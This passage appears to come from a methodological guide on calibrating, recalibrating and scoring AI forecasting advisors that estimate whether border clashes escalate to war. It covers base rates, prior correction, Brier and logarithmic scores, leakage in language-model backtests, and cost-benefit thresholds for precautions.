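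Three days without a mobilization is also evidence. It occurs in 40% of the escalating cases and 80% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the estimate falls from 13% to 7%. An adviser who raises the estimate after every bad sign but never lowers it when an expected one fails to appear will drift towards predicting war.

### Find indicators in past crises

Likelihood ratios should come from counting past cases. The ICBe dataset is the best source for sequences of events. In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) studied 475 crises using ICBe and events that a language model had extracted from the same crisis histories. They treated each sentence that described an event as one step and trained a model to predict how many steps remained before the crisis ended.

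Ultimatums, broken-off negotiations, mobilizations and weapons tests pointed to a longer crisis. Mediation, unconditional offers and withdrawals pointed to an earlier end. Battles also pointed to an earlier end, but less strongly, probably because heavy fighting can settle a dispute.

The result for battles shows why these findings can't be read as likelihood ratios for war. Douglass and colleagues measured how long a crisis lasted, and a crisis can end quickly because one side has been crushed. Their list is a good source of candidates, but a team would have to go back to the events and count how often each one came before a war and how often before a peaceful end. Even those counts may exaggerate the link to war, since a historian is more likely to mention a mobilization that led to war than one that did not.

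A likelihood ratio can also apply to a different outcome from the one being forecast. Iakhnis and James found that violent acts set off full crises about twice as often as near crises, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2 for an incident becoming a full crisis. That ratio is of little use for estimating whether a full crisis will become a war.

Douglass and colleagues also warn that their design can't separate causes from signs. Mediators may arrive when a crisis is already winding down. A forecaster can use mediation as a sign whether or not it shortens crises, but an advisor that recommended it because mediated crises end sooner would be going beyond the evidence.

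### Do not count the same signal twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is only valid if each piece of evidence adds something new. A government that is preparing for war may mobilize, issue an ultimatum and break off talks in the same week. If each of these has a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying all three gives 27 and raises the ministry's 13% to 80%. But if the three nearly always occur together, the second and third add almost nothing, and the probability should stay close to the 31% that one of them alone would give.

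The simplest remedy is to treat the three acts as one indicator and count how often they occurred together. Another is to fit a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which tends to keep one of several overlapping predictors and set the coefficients of the others to zero. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, applied this method to more than 600,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The lasso dropped two of the four predictors, including the forecaster's past accuracy.

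Martin also compared networks that modelled the links between predictors with networks that assumed no links, scoring them only on how well they ranked forecasts. Both did equally well, but this doesn't show that ignoring the links leaves the probabilities accurate, because double counting can push them far too high without changing the ranking.

The number of wars limits how many indicators a team can use. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, explains that rare events are hard to model because there are few of them, not because they are a small percentage of cases. Having 20 events in 1,000 cases is a problem, while 200 in 10,000 may be enough. A common rule of thumb asks for at least ten events per predictor. By that rule, the 79 to 99 confrontations that killed 1,000 soldiers would support eight or nine indicators, and a watch list of fifty would mostly fit noise.

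Letting a language model estimate the ratios has worked poorly in two studies. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found that explicit updating with likelihoods estimated by a model was less accurate than letting the model revise its forecast informally. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested a chain of five AI agents that read the evidence piece by piece, each updating the previous agent's probability. On 250 questions from prediction markets, this method had a Brier score of 0.252, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. These results don't count against the formula, because the models were guessing its inputs. A team should count the ratios from past cases and do the multiplication in a spreadsheet.

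### Correct a model trained on too many escalations

Suppose that developers train a model on 1,000 past incidents, half of which escalated. If the model has learned well, its odds for a new incident equal the odds in its training data multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Dividing by the training odds leaves the likelihood ratio, which can then multiply the true odds:

corrected odds = model's odds × (true odds ÷ training odds)

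Prior correction multiplies the model's odds by the true odds of escalation divided by the odds in the training data. If the model gives a 70% chance of escalation, its odds are 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or 2.33. The training odds are 1, because half the training cases escalated. If the true rate is 5%, the true odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.0526. The corrected odds are 2.33 × 0.0526 ÷ 1, or 0.123, which is a probability of 11%.

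| Model's probability | Corrected for a true rate of 5% | Corrected for a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 70% | 11% | 21% |
| 90% | 32% | 50% |
| 95% | 50% | 68% |

If 5% of incidents lead to war, the model's estimate must reach 95% before the corrected probability of war is 50%. The correction doesn't change how the model ranks incidents by risk, so it can't fix a bad ranking.

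King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, set out this correction for logistic regression, where it means subtracting a constant from the intercept, the part of the formula that doesn't depend on the evidence. In their main example, data on pairs of countries since the Second World War, only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly entries, or 0.34%, recorded a war. Because collecting detailed evidence on every entry would be very expensive, they recommend studying all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful cases, then correcting the result. This can save up to 99% of the cost of collecting data. Training a model on data in which half the incidents escalate can therefore be sensible, as long as the correction is applied.

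They also warn that ordinary logistic regression errs in the other direction in small samples, giving rare events too low a probability, and they provide a second adjustment that raises it. A team that applies only the first adjustment may underestimate the risk of war. Zelig, a software package that implements both, also accepts a range for the true rate, such as 5% to 10%. The model's 70% then becomes 11% to 21%, which better reflects the uncertainty when the comparison groups give different rates.

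Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, tested the correction on medical data. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of two kinds of patient, then tested them on patients where only 20% were of the first kind. Correcting for the true rate raised accuracy from 67% to 78% for diabetes, from 68% to 79% for liver disease, and from 91% to 93% for breast cancer.

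They also offer a method for when the true rate is unknown. It starts with a guess at the rate, uses that guess to correct the probability for every new case, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. This worked fairly well, but on artificial data with a true rate of 10%, its final estimates averaged 14.7%. An advisor on war would do better to take its rate from the historical record.

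### When prior correction fails

The formula assumes that escalating and contained cases each look the same in the training data as in real life, and that only their proportions may differ. King and Zeng's example of how this assumption can fail is a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. The patients differ from the sample in more than their cancer, because they also seek medical care and had the right tests.

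The equivalent mistake here would be to train the model on escalations from wargame transcripts and contained incidents from coastguard logs. The model could learn to distinguish transcripts from logs instead of escalations from contained incidents, and dividing its odds by 19 would not fix that. Wargames also tend to include clear ultimatums and reliable intelligence, whereas a real crisis may begin with two governments disagreeing about who fired. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* argues more generally that corrections for changed proportions may fail when the cases within each class also change.

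A general-purpose language model was not trained on a list of incidents with known outcomes, so it has no training rate to put in the formula. A team has to assume an effective rate, and the corrected probability depends heavily on that assumption. If the true rate is 5% and the model gives 70%, the corrected probability is 11% for an effective training rate of 50%, 33% for a rate of 20%, and 70% for a rate of 5%. The team could ask the model how often border clashes lead to war, but the answer may be a statistic from its training text that has little influence on its forecasts for detailed cases.

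A wrong guess about a model's bias can also lead a ministry to miss a coming war. Lu found that language models were fairly well calibrated for events they gave less than a 10% chance, but badly overconfident about events they considered likely. If such an advisor gave a justified 5% chance of escalation, and the ministry corrected it as though half the incidents in the training set had escalated, the result would be 0.3%. Prior correction therefore suits a purpose-built model with a known training set, while a language model's bias has to be measured.

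### Recalibrate on cases the model has not seen

Recalibration compares a model's past forecasts with what happened and fits a curve that converts forecast probabilities into observed frequencies. The cases must have outcomes that were not available to the model.

The most common method, Platt scaling, converts each forecast to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), multiplies it by one number and adds another. The added number shifts every forecast up or down. The multiplier spreads forecasts out towards 0% and 100% or draws them in towards 50%. Prior correction is the special case in which the multiplier is 1 and the shift comes from the two base rates. Platt scaling instead estimates both numbers from outcomes, so it doesn't require the training rate.

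Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls. It can leave low forecasts alone and cut high ones, which is the correction that fits Lu's results. But it needs more data, and with few wars in the data it would assign a probability of zero to every forecast below the lowest one that preceded a war, which is dangerous in a warning system. When data are plentiful, the choice hardly matters. On 4,974 questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, isotonic regression had a Brier score of 0.0756 and Platt scaling 0.0757.

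Recalibration helps some models much more than others. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of four models that had no special training by 0.077 to 0.102, but improved those of three models trained for the task by at most 0.007. Murphy found small gains for Kimi K2.5 but no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Even the direction of the correction can differ between models. Alur and colleagues used Platt scaling to push hedged forecasts away from 50%. Li, Tao and colleagues found that their models overestimated the chance that things would happen, so they pulled forecasts towards 30%, with a stronger pull on those above it. Their formula turns 70% into 50%, and it improved all nine of the other forecasting methods they tested, on two sets of questions. If a ministry pushed forecasts away from 50% when its model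 already overestimated the chance of escalation, it would make its false alarms worse.

Li, Tao and colleagues also tested what happens when the true rate changes. They reweighted their questions so that between 10% and 90% of the events happened, estimated the new rate from 30 questions, and moved the forecasts towards it. This improved the scores every time. The result is good evidence for the method in general but weak evidence that it works for forecasting war, because only five of the 250 prediction-market questions were about geopolitics.

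The shortage of wars is the main obstacle. If 5% of incidents escalate, 200 incidents that are too recent for the training data will include about ten wars, barely enough for Platt scaling. The team can fit Platt scaling's two numbers on a large set of general forecasting questions, fit them again on the incidents, and take a weighted average, as *When Do Language Models Add Value?* does for its small categories. With that paper's weighting, a fit on 200 incidents would get 80% of the weight, and a fit on 30 would get 38%. The team can also ask the model about lower levels of force. Nearly a third of recorded confrontations killed at least one soldier, so 200 incidents might include about 60 fatal ones. If the model greatly overestimates the chance of a first death, it may well overestimate the chance of war too, though perhaps by a different amount.

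The team should compare the recalibrated forecast with its own count-based estimate. It shouldn't multiply the forecast into that estimate as another indicator, because both draw on the same reports of the mobilization. If the count gives 31% and the advisor gives 8%, the team should find out which facts account for the gap before choosing a number between them.

### Put the base rate in the prompt

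Telling the model the base rate takes much less work than recalibrating it, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts with four models on 100 questions. Asking the model to start with the historical frequency of similar events improved the Brier score by 0.011, and asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen improved it by 0.014. Neither gain was statistically significant in the main analysis, though both were in a simpler one. Asking the model to use Bayesian reasoning made the score clearly worse, by 0.030.

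The models date from 2024, and the prompts asked them to recall a base rate instead of supplying one. Murphy did supply a base rate for questions about economic and other data series, but it made almost no difference to an agent that could search for better information. Supplying the current market price for questions traded on prediction markets helped substantially, so the agent could use a number when it was informative.

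A rate for fatal border clashes might be more useful than Murphy's general rates, because a model is unlikely to find it by searching the news. The ministry should give the count as well as the percentage ("58 of 578") and state the starting level, target and deadline. It should also settle the prompt before recalibrating. If it fits a correction to forecasts made without the base rate and later adds the rate to the prompt, it may correct the same bias twice and make the forecasts too low.

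### "Every crisis is unique"

Many diplomats and historians would object to all of this because no two crises are alike. The leaders, weapons and grievances differ, so a rate from 578 confrontations since 1816 seems irrelevant to these two governments this week.

A base rate is useful even though every crisis is different. Analysts can start from it and then adjust the estimate for the ways the current crisis differs from earlier ones. An expert who rejects such comparisons still relies on them, since nobody could call an ultimatum alarming without some idea of what followed earlier ultimatums. Writing the comparison down lets other people check whether the expert has remembered the ultimatums that didn't lead to escalation.

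Some evidence also suggests that skipping this step makes forecasts worse. On the 250 prediction-market questions, 23% of the events happened, and a constant forecast of 23% scored better than all nine of the AI methods that Li, Tao and colleagues used for comparison, even though those methods read up to 20 documents per question. The constant forecast had an unfair advantage, because nobody would have known the exact rate in advance, but it used no information about the individual questions.

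The objection is much stronger when it is about the choice of group. The border clash could have a base rate of 10% or 25%, depending on the group, and there is no formula for deciding which is right. For a confrontation between two nuclear powers, there may be no adequate group. Douglass and colleagues suggest comparing a crisis with the past cases whose events up to that point were most similar, and note that finding no close match is also useful information. The ministry should give a wide range when there is no close match.

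### "Base rates blind analysts to change"

Other critics worry that an analyst who knows that 95% of confrontations stay below 1,000 deaths will dismiss evidence that a particular one will be deadlier. In early 2022, Russia had more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and an analyst who still estimated a 5% chance of at least 1,000 deaths would have been badly wrong.

That analyst would have used the wrong group and then failed to update on the evidence. The 5% rate covers all confrontations, including brief threats and displays of force, and few of those involve an invasion force on a neighbour's border. The odds formula puts no limit on how far evidence can move a forecast. Starting from 5%, a combined likelihood ratio of 19 brings the estimate to 50%, and a ratio of 100 brings it to 84%. To use ratios this large, the analyst has to say which evidence is that strong and why.

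This method works less well when incidents become more likely to escalate. If the true rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the next 30 incidents would include, on average, three wars instead of one or two, and either number could easily occur by chance. Even at the higher rate, there would be a 4% chance of no war. A ministry that waited for enough wars to confirm the change would learn of it too late. It can watch for a rise in the share of incidents that kill anyone, which would show up sooner, and it can give recent years more weight. It should also include a higher rate among those it shows officials, such as 10% alongside 5%, so that they can see how much the advice depends on the past rate still holding.

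## Scoring an advisor when escalation is rare

A ministry that has corrected its advisor's probabilities still has to test the forecasts. The share that came true is a poor measure when escalation is rare. If 5% of incidents escalate, an advisor that always predicts "no escalation" is right 95% of the time without identifying any of the incidents that do escalate.

### The Brier score and its three parts

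The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if war follows and 0.09 if it doesn't.

Take 1,000 incidents of which 50 escalate. An advisor that says 5% every time scores 0.0475, one that says 30% every time scores 0.11, and one that says 0% every time scores 0.05. The score has three parts, which help to explain these results:

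Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability and resolution are both calculated by grouping incidents that received the same forecast. Reliability is the squared gap between a group's forecast and the share of the group that escalated, averaged over all incidents. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the squared gap between a group's share and the overall share, averaged the same way, so it is high when the groups differ a lot in how often they escalated. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus that share (0.05 × 0.95), so it is the same for every advisor scored on these incidents.

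| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% every time | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |
| 5% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 30% every time | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.1100 |
| 19% with a warning, 0.7% without | 0 | 0.0061 | 0.0475 | 0.0414 |
| 90% with a warning, 0.7% without | 0.1180 | 0.0061 | 0.0475 | 0.1593 |

The last two rows are for an advisor whose 235 warnings include 45 of the 50 wars. It sorts the incidents the same way in both rows, so its resolution doesn't change. Saying 90% instead of 19% when it warns nearly quadruples its Brier score. Recalibration can fix that, but it can't add resolution to an advisor that always says 5%.

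Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to get the same numbers. Reliability is how much recalibration improves the score (0.1593 − 0.0414, apart from rounding), and resolution is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on always forecasting the base rate (0.0475 − 0.0414). The same subtractions work for other scores.

### The advisor that never warns

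An advisor that always forecasts 0% misses all 50 wars, yet its Brier score is only 0.0025 worse than the base rate's. An advisor that always forecasts 10% gets the same score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that for any event that happens less than half the time, a forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true rate.

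The logarithmic score penalizes such an advisor much more heavily. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to what happened, so lower is again better. When a war occurs, the advisor scores 3.0 if it had given war a 5% probability, 6.9 if it had given 0.1%, and infinity if it had given 0%.

| Forecast every time | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0500 | Infinite |
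| 0.1% | 0.0499 | 0.346 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 10% | 0.0500 | 0.215 |
| 30% | 0.1100 | 0.399 |

Jewson (2004) goes too far in *The problem with the Brier score* by urging forecasters to abandon the score for this reason. Both the Brier and logarithmic scores are "proper", meaning that an advisor gets its best expected result by stating the true probability. With the logarithmic score, however, one case can decide the result. A single war to which the advisor gave a 0.01% chance adds as much to its penalty as 180 contained incidents to which it gave a 5% chance of escalating. Serafini and colleagues suggest choosing a score according to its use, and they lean towards the logarithmic score for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths.

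A ministry should report both scores. It can keep the logarithmic score finite by announcing before the test that any forecast below 0.1% will count as 0.1%. It should also list each war with the forecast the advisor gave, because neither score reflects how much harm a missed war does. Even on the logarithmic score, an advisor that always forecasts 0.1% does better than one that always forecasts 30%.

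### Beating the base rate

When 5% of incidents escalate, an advisor that never warns gets a Brier score of 0.05, which a vendor could truthfully advertise as far better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Always answering 5% scores 0.0475 and takes no knowledge of any particular incident, so that is the score to beat. The advisor that says 19% or 0.7% improves on that baseline by 13% on the Brier score and 27% on the logarithmic score. The ministry should take the base rate from the historical record before the test begins. It should also check whether the advisor beats the ministry's own count-based estimates, which is harder.

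*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared six language models with the base rate on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models received only the question, without news or search. On about 1,500 questions that closed after June 2025, a constant forecast equal to the share of "yes" answers scored 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, an improvement of 11% to 15%. The larger of two Qwen models did not significantly beat the constant forecast, and the smaller one did worse. Newer versions and more expensive tiers of Claude did not do significantly better than older and cheaper ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

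In the three-way split, Opus had a resolution of 0.034 and a reliability of 0.012, so perfect recalibration would have raised its advantage over the base rate from 0.022 to 0.034.

These results need some caution. June 2025 falls before the training cutoffs of three of the four Claude models, and about 480 of the 1,152 questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered had closed by its cutoff in January 2026. Its training data may have included some of the answers, though it scored no better than Sonnet 4.5. Developers have since released stronger models, and a model that can search the news would probably do better. The study is most useful as an example of the test, because 0.19 would have looked like a clear success without the base rate for comparison.

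### How many incidents a verdict takes

Suppose an advisor gives every incident a 10% chance of escalating to war when the true rate is 5%. Over 240 incidents, its forecasts imply 24 wars, but about 12 happen. A test needs roughly 240 incidents to catch this error 80% of the time (80% power) while wrongly faulting a calibrated advisor 5% of the time (5% significance). The table applies the same standard to other errors.

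| Advisor says | True rate | Incidents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | About 25 |
| 10% | 5% | About 240 |
| 6% | 5% | About 4,200 |
| 2% | 1% | About 1,300 |

An advisor that greatly overestimates the risk of escalation is therefore easy to detect, but small errors are very hard to detect. Showing that a good advisor is good also takes a lot of data. The advisor that forecasts either 19% or 0.7% would need about 620 incidents before its Brier score reliably beat the score from always forecasting the base rate, but only about 290 with the logarithmic score, which is another reason to report both.

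All these figures hold only if incidents are independent, so the ministry should count the separate rivalries in its data and allow for linked clashes in its confidence intervals. Serafini and colleagues recommend preferring one forecaster to another only when the interval for the difference in their scores excludes zero. Under this rule, the verdict for rare events will often be that there is not enough data.

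### Nuclear use

If an event has not happened in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*, because an event with that probability would be absent from all *n* cases only about 5% of the time. A hundred crises without nuclear use are compatible with any risk up to about 3% per crisis. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% would take 3,000 such crises, and the International Crisis Behavior project counts only 512 crises of all kinds since 1918.

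If one advisor puts the chance of nuclear use in each crisis at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%, 100 crises might not show which is right. Even if the 1% estimate is correct, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 would involve nuclear use. Even 10,000 cases can be too few. In an example from Serafini and colleagues, one forecaster gives each of 10,000 cases a 0.1% chance of an event, and the other gives a third of that. Any total from 2 to 12 events does not settle the choice between them, though the expected total is 10 if 0.1% is exactly right.

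A ministry should not accept a claim that an advisor is calibrated on nuclear use, because nobody can show that it is. Good scores on border clashes are some evidence of general judgement, but they can't be applied to nuclear use, because escalating from a border war to a nuclear strike involves different decisions and there is no record of it to check forecasts against. An official who wants a probability of nuclear use should get it as a judgement with the reasoning behind it, without a calibration score.

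### Why a model can't be told to forget

A few hundred incidents are easy to find in the historical record, but a language model's training data probably includes how they ended, a flaw called leakage. The easy remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that remedy by telling nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 when answering 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some of the questions had closed before every model's training cutoff, and the rest had closed after all of the cutoffs. Without the instruction, the models scored much better on the older questions, though human forecasters had found the two sets about equally hard. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage overall, but only a third on politics and geopolitics, where it worked worst.

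In one case, the question was whether a new country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and said that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified, although Turkey's parliament did not vote on Finland's membership until March 2023. Most leaks are harder to spot. About 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to later events, but the advantage remained. It was larger in models trained to reason at length.

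The wording of the instruction matters too. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* that telling a model to "use only information available before" a date leaks less than telling it to "assume today is" that date, and that either instruction works better before the question than after it. They also trained two small models to check answers against a cutoff, which cut leakage by about 40 percentage points. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks a model's explanation into separate claims and checks the date of each. That would catch the NATO answer, but it would help less if later information had changed the model's probability and the model had given a plausible reason that didn't mention it.

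The 52% may be too high. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) scored five leading models only on questions that closed after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized any answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, apparently because models know more about the world near their cutoff. Some of the advantage that Li, Wang and colleagues measured could therefore be legitimate background knowledge. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate such knowledge from memorized answers. They recommend comparing the model with a second one that has a similar profile and could not have seen the answers.

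By their account, leakage does the most harm when an outcome surprised people at the time and the press then covered it heavily. This is a problem for crisis forecasting because most wars fit that description. Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve an advisor's score. If an advisor with no memory of a war that happened would have given it a 10% chance, its Brier score would be 0.81, where lower is better. A partial memory that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 55%, lowers the score to 0.20, which is three-quarters of the improvement from knowing the outcome outright.

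### A test set that resists recitation

The safest historical cases to use are those that ended at least some months after the model's training cutoff. The margin is needed because *OracleProto* (2026) cites research showing that a model's effective cutoff can vary by topic. There will seldom be enough of these cases. If a ministry adds older ones, picked by a fixed rule, it can make it harder for the model to recite their outcomes from memory and then measure how much it still does.

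The test set should include escalated and contained incidents in their natural proportions, or be weighted to restore them, because the mix can change which model ranks first. *SocietyBench*, by Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), tested six models on five real episodes, including a conflict between the United States and Iran, with about as many events that happened as events that didn't. On a 100-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84 on the events that didn't happen and 46 on those that did, while GPT-5.5 scored 78 and 74. GPT-5.5 led overall, but in a set where 95% of the events didn't happen, the same scores would put Claude ahead, 82 to 78.

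Part of that reversal comes from the scale, which uses the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it. When 5% of incidents escalate, such a scale gives an average of 95 points for always forecasting 0% and 90.5 for always forecasting the correct 5%. Wang and colleagues also tried the Brier and logarithmic scores, which ranked the models in the same order on their balanced questions. For rare events, a ministry should not use the unsquared score.

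The documents for each case should be copies archived before the moment of decision. Live web pages can be updated afterward, which probably let later news into Li, Li and Zhou's study of the 2026 Iran war.

The testers should then disguise the case. Wang and colleagues replaced every name and shifted all the dates in an episode by the same amount, up to 180 days, which kept the intervals between events intact. Three other models then tried to identify the episode. If any of them succeeded, the team revised the disguise or dropped the episode. Restoring the real names and dates raised scores on the probability questions by only one point on average, which suggests that the scores depended little on memory of the real events.

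Disguising cases can also fail. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of business forecasts, began with 38 disguised changes at real organizations, and for 37 of them, at least one model identified the source. A model can recognize a case without knowing how it ended, so the researchers also asked each model about the outcomes, mixing in questions about invented changes. A model that confidently "remembers" an invented change is guessing. The researchers excluded 29 combinations of model and case in which the model seemed to know the result. A ministry could run the same check on a crisis advisor, using invented border clashes.

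Disguising the states in a case removes information. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question about eclipses that became unanswerable after a program replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with codes. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a finding from finance that when company details are hidden, the information lost usually outweighs the bias removed. In a crisis, the identity of the states provides evidence, such as Israel's dependence on reservists in 1967. The dossier should state those facts in general terms, such as that one side has called up much of its workforce, both have fought before, and neither has nuclear weapons. The testers should also run every case with the real names and compare the two scores.

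Matched pairs are a more direct check for recitation. Testers pair a real case with an altered version whose evidence points to the opposite ending. For the Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022, the altered version might have the missile hit a barracks during a mobilization, with India claiming the strike. An advisor that reads the evidence should give a much higher risk for the altered version, while one that remembers that nothing followed the real incident may give nearly the same low figure for both. Because the altered version has no real outcome to score against, testers should check only whether the forecast moves in the right direction and by a sensible amount.

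### Live forecasts

Only forecasts about the future rule out leakage completely. Before each period, the ministry should write down the rule for which incidents count, the questions, the deadlines, the model version and the prompt. It can then publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the contents, as *RehearsalBench* did with its test materials. Outsiders can then check later that nobody dropped embarrassing forecasts, and the forecasts can stay secret.

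The rule matters because people tend to choose dramatic moments. Li, Li and Zhou used 11 moments from the Iran war, which fell on six dates. They chose them as turning points, partly from interviews with five people in the region. That is reasonable for a study of how models reason, but a calibration test built that way would contain far too much escalation.

Testing an advisor on 240 live confrontations would take about ten years, since Gibler and Miller's data has about 940 from 1974 to 2014, or 23 a year. The developer would have replaced the model many times by then. To get results sooner, the developer should ask about many small incidents, such as interceptions, seized boats and shots across a border, and about lower levels of force as well as war. Suppose that 30% of confrontations lead to at least one military death and the advisor says 60%. About 25 cases, or roughly one year's worth,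 would expose that error. The developer should keep collecting war forecasts in the meantime.

Each question needs several separate runs because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues ran each question three times and averaged the results. Averaging makes an advisor look more accurate than it will be if officials consult it only once. If three runs give 2%, 10% and 18%, a single run will on average score 0.0043 worse than their 10% average would. This is about 70% of the good advisor's advantage over the base rate in the example. The ministry should score the advisor the way officials will use it, and report the spread between runs.

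An evaluation should also break down the results by region and type of dispute, using groups chosen in advance. An advisor that raises false alarms about one region and misses wars in another can look calibrated overall. Small groups will often be inconclusive, though. The prediction-market study had only 34 recent questions on geopolitics, too few to choose confidently between Opus 4.1, which scored 0.102 on them, and Opus 4.6, which scored 0.229. If a region has had 40 incidents and no wars, the upper bound on its rate of escalation to war is about 7.5%, so those incidents can't show that a 5% forecast is too high.

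### The scorecard

The figures in this scorecard come from the example with 1,000 incidents and 50 wars. The "over-alarmed" advisor gives 90% with every warning, and the "never warns" advisor gives 0.1% every time.

| Entry | A sound advisor | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents, wars and separate rivalries | Several hundred incidents, with wars near their natural share | Half the cases are wars, or most come from one conflict |
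| Average forecast against the actual rate | 5% against 5% | Over-alarmed: 22% against 5%. Never warns: 0.1% against 5% |
| Brier improvement on the base rate, with interval | 13% | Over-alarmed: −235%. Never warns: −5%, which is easy to overlook |
| Logarithmic improvement on the base rate, with interval | 27% | Never warns: −74% |
| Reliability | Near 0 | Over-alarmed: 0.118 |
| Resolution | 0.006 | Zero if the advisor only repeats the base rate |
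| Every war, with the forecast it received | Most wars had forecasts well above 5% | Missed wars: many had forecasts below 5% |
| Spread between repeated runs | Small beside the gap between risky and safe incidents | Erratic: the same incident gets 2% and 18% |
| Real names against disguised names | Similar scores | Recitation or reliance on reputation: the scores differ widely |
| Matched pairs | The forecast moves with the evidence | Recitation: both versions get nearly the same forecast |
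| Historical cases against live forecasts | Similar improvement on the base rate | Leakage: excellent on old cases, no better than the base rate on live ones |
| Results by region and type of dispute | No group clearly miscalibrated | False alarms in one group cancel misses in another |
| Nuclear use | "Cannot be tested", with the number of cases and the 3/*n* bound | The vendor reports a calibration score |

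## Deciding when the advisor may warn, and who checks it

An official who knows the chance of war is 13% still has to decide how to respond. That decision depends on the downsides of each precaution, how much harm a war would do, and how the precaution would change the risk of war.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance of war if the ministry does nothing more, and *q* the chance if it takes a precaution. Let *L* be the loss from a war and *C* the cost of the precaution. The expected loss is *p* × *L* without the precaution and *q* × *L* + *C* with it. The precaution is worth taking when the second figure is smaller, which rearranges to:

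(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

In words, the fall in risk times the loss from war must exceed the cost of the precaution.

The border clash has an estimated 13% chance of leading to war, and we can suppose that a war would do $50 billion of harm, counting deaths. (All the figures here are invented.) The ministry could quietly pull its patrols back from the line and telephone the other capital, at a cost of $20 million. If that lowers the risk from 13% to 12%, it prevents an expected $500 million of harm, 25 times its cost.

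Mobilization is different because the other side can see it and may prepare to strike first. Suppose it costs $1 billion and raises the risk from 13% to 18%. The fall in risk is then minus five percentage points, so under this rule the ministry should not mobilize, even if it were free.

The rule leaves out the possibility that a ready army may lose less if war comes. If *M* is the loss from a war that begins after the precaution, the fuller rule is to mobilize when *p* × *L* > *q* × *M* + *C*. Suppose that mobilizing cuts the loss from a war from $50 billion to $40 billion. The expected loss is $6.5 billion without mobilizing (13% of 50) and $8.2 billion with it (18% of 40, plus 1), so the ministry should still hold back. If mobilizing always adds five percentage points to the risk of war, it is worthwhile only when the risk without it is above 30%.

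| Precaution | Cost | Effect | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull back patrols and telephone | $20 million | Cuts the risk by a thirteenth | 0.5% |
| Evacuate border villages | $500 million | Cuts the loss from a war by $5 billion | 10% |
| Mobilize | $1 billion | Adds five points to the risk, cuts the loss by $10 billion | 30% |

An advisor therefore needs a separate warning level for each precaution. The advisor from the earlier examples gives 19% when it warns and 0.7% when it doesn't. Both figures are above the 0.5% threshold for the telephone call and below the 30% threshold for mobilizing, so the ministry should call after every incident and never mobilize on the basis of this advisor's warning. The warning affects only the decision to evacuate.

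These thresholds depend heavily on guesses that no advisor has been shown to make well. Once the other side has mobilized and the risk has risen to 31%, mobilizing in reply yields a net gain of $0.1 billion if it adds five points to the risk, but a net loss of $0.3 billion if it adds six. The ministry therefore needs a forecast of how the rival will react to each precaution. The loss from war is also uncertain, and a ministry that estimates it from a typical war will set its thresholds too high.

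### Forecasts that change what happens

The historical rate of war already reflects human caution. Governments that saw danger often acted to reduce it, such as by sending a letter of regret or moving troops out of range. Nobody knows how many more confrontations would have become wars if they had not.

Suppose that 15% of incidents would lead to war if leaders ignored them, and that leaders' caution reduces this to 5%. An advisor trained on past incidents would forecast 5%. If that forecast reassures leaders so much that they ignore half of all incidents, the rate rises to 10%, twice the forecast, even though the forecast was accurate for past incidents.

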